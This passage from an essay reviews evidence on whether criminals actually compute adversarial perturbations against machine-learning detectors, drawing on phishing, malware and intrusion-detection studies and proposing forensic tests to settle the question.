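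The phishing pages with altered logos count as an incident because criminals made them. According to the entry, "adversarial examples" turned up in the detector's logs, but people had modified the logos by hand, and other parts of the system caught the pages. Draganovic and colleagues use "adversarial webpage" even more loosely, for any phishing page that got past the detector's stricter threshold, whatever its maker intended. This wording could mislead readers into counting such cases as evidence that attackers compute perturbations.

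Cunningham (2026) reports that MITRE has added new case studies to the catalogue and a filter for how mature each technique is. A case study that helps show whether real attackers use these methods would also state how the attacker chose the changes to the input.

Recent studies of phishing that reached its targets describe other methods. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, analyses messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months. All of the messages had passed every security layer. The senders used cloaking, which shows automated scanners a harmless page and shows the phishing page only to likely victims. The classifier never receives the phishing page, so attackers don't need to perturb it. The senders also sent few messages at a time and registered web domains long in advance.

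IRONSCALES, an email security company, describes a phishing message that pretended to come from the website builder Squarespace. The sender broke up Squarespace's name in the message headers with invisible characters. The name was legible only in an image, which most text scanners don't read. Spammers have long hidden text this way.

The closest match to an adversarial image is in *Visual obfuscation*, a page by the security company Push Security on the methods of phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building phishing sites. According to the company, a slight blur or a colour shift too subtle for people to notice can be enough to defeat a tool that compares screenshots. Attackers use kits that can vary a page's layout, logos, backgrounds and colours almost without limit, and one kit, NakedPages, also randomises the page's title. These attackers are searching for an input that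 the classifier gets wrong, but they produce many random variants instead of computing the best one.

Surveys of people who build machine-learning systems can't fill the gap in evidence about real attacks, because people who don't monitor their models for attacks won't have many to report. The surveys show that few practitioners were worried about security. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners whether they secured their models, one replied "Why do so?", and a 2021 survey by Boenisch and colleagues is titled *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*.

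*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, repeats the sceptical claim that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade one. It relies for this on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it doesn't count as an independent search for such attacks.

### Would anyone notice?

A lack of reports is weak evidence that attackers don't use these methods, because a successful evasion doesn't set off an alert. A detector that accepts a perturbed file logs it as harmless. The victim may later discover a theft, but an investigator who finds the malware has no particular reason to ask why the classifier missed it, since classifiers miss ordinary malware too.

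Attackers could also be using a method from this literature, such as random search, without computing gradients, so looking only for gradients may miss them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, much as the paper's own attack does but without the gradient. In Anderson and colleagues' malware tests, random changes did about as well as learned ones.

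Computed attacks are also getting cheaper. Researchers publish their attack programs, and anyone can download the CLIP models that Zhang and colleagues used as surrogates. If Berlin is right that engineering is the main expense, AI agents that write code reduce it. Lower costs make computed attacks more likely in future, but they don't show that criminals have started using them.

The sceptical argument is also weaker for attacks where people mustn't notice the change. A spammer can tolerate odd spelling, but someone who alters a news photograph so that a model calls it fake needs the photograph to look normal to everyone who sees it. A crop or heavy blur could give the attack away.

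Phishing falls in between, because a page has to fool both the detector and the victim. Most of the pages that Draganovic and colleagues received from a security company were poorly made. The researchers showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most people recognised some as fake, but the best ones fooled nearly everyone, including people with IT expertise. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) found that people who said they visited a brand's website more often were worse at spotting phishing pages, probably because they were overconfident. If victims overlook visible flaws, phishers gain less from making their changes invisible.

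### What data would decide the matter?

Apruzzese and colleagues call for research on the forensics of adversarial examples, to help investigators tell how an attacker made one. With a phishing page, an investigator could subtract the genuine logo from the altered one. A blur or a crop is easy to recognise because one or two settings can reproduce it. If the difference looks like noise but changes a classifier's score far more than random noise of the same size, somebody probably computed it. The investigator would need the original image file from the phishing page, since compressing a screenshot could destroy the pattern.

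The most informative pages are those that a detector accepted as harmless but that victims later reported or blocklists later included as phishing. A company could test a random sample of them and publish the results along with the number of pages it scanned. If a reliable test found no computed perturbations in a sample of 3,000, the true share of such pages containing them would probably be below 0.1%.

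Investigators could also look for attack code in phishing kits and on computers that police seize. Query logs might reveal an attack that relied on many queries, but not a transfer attack from a public model.
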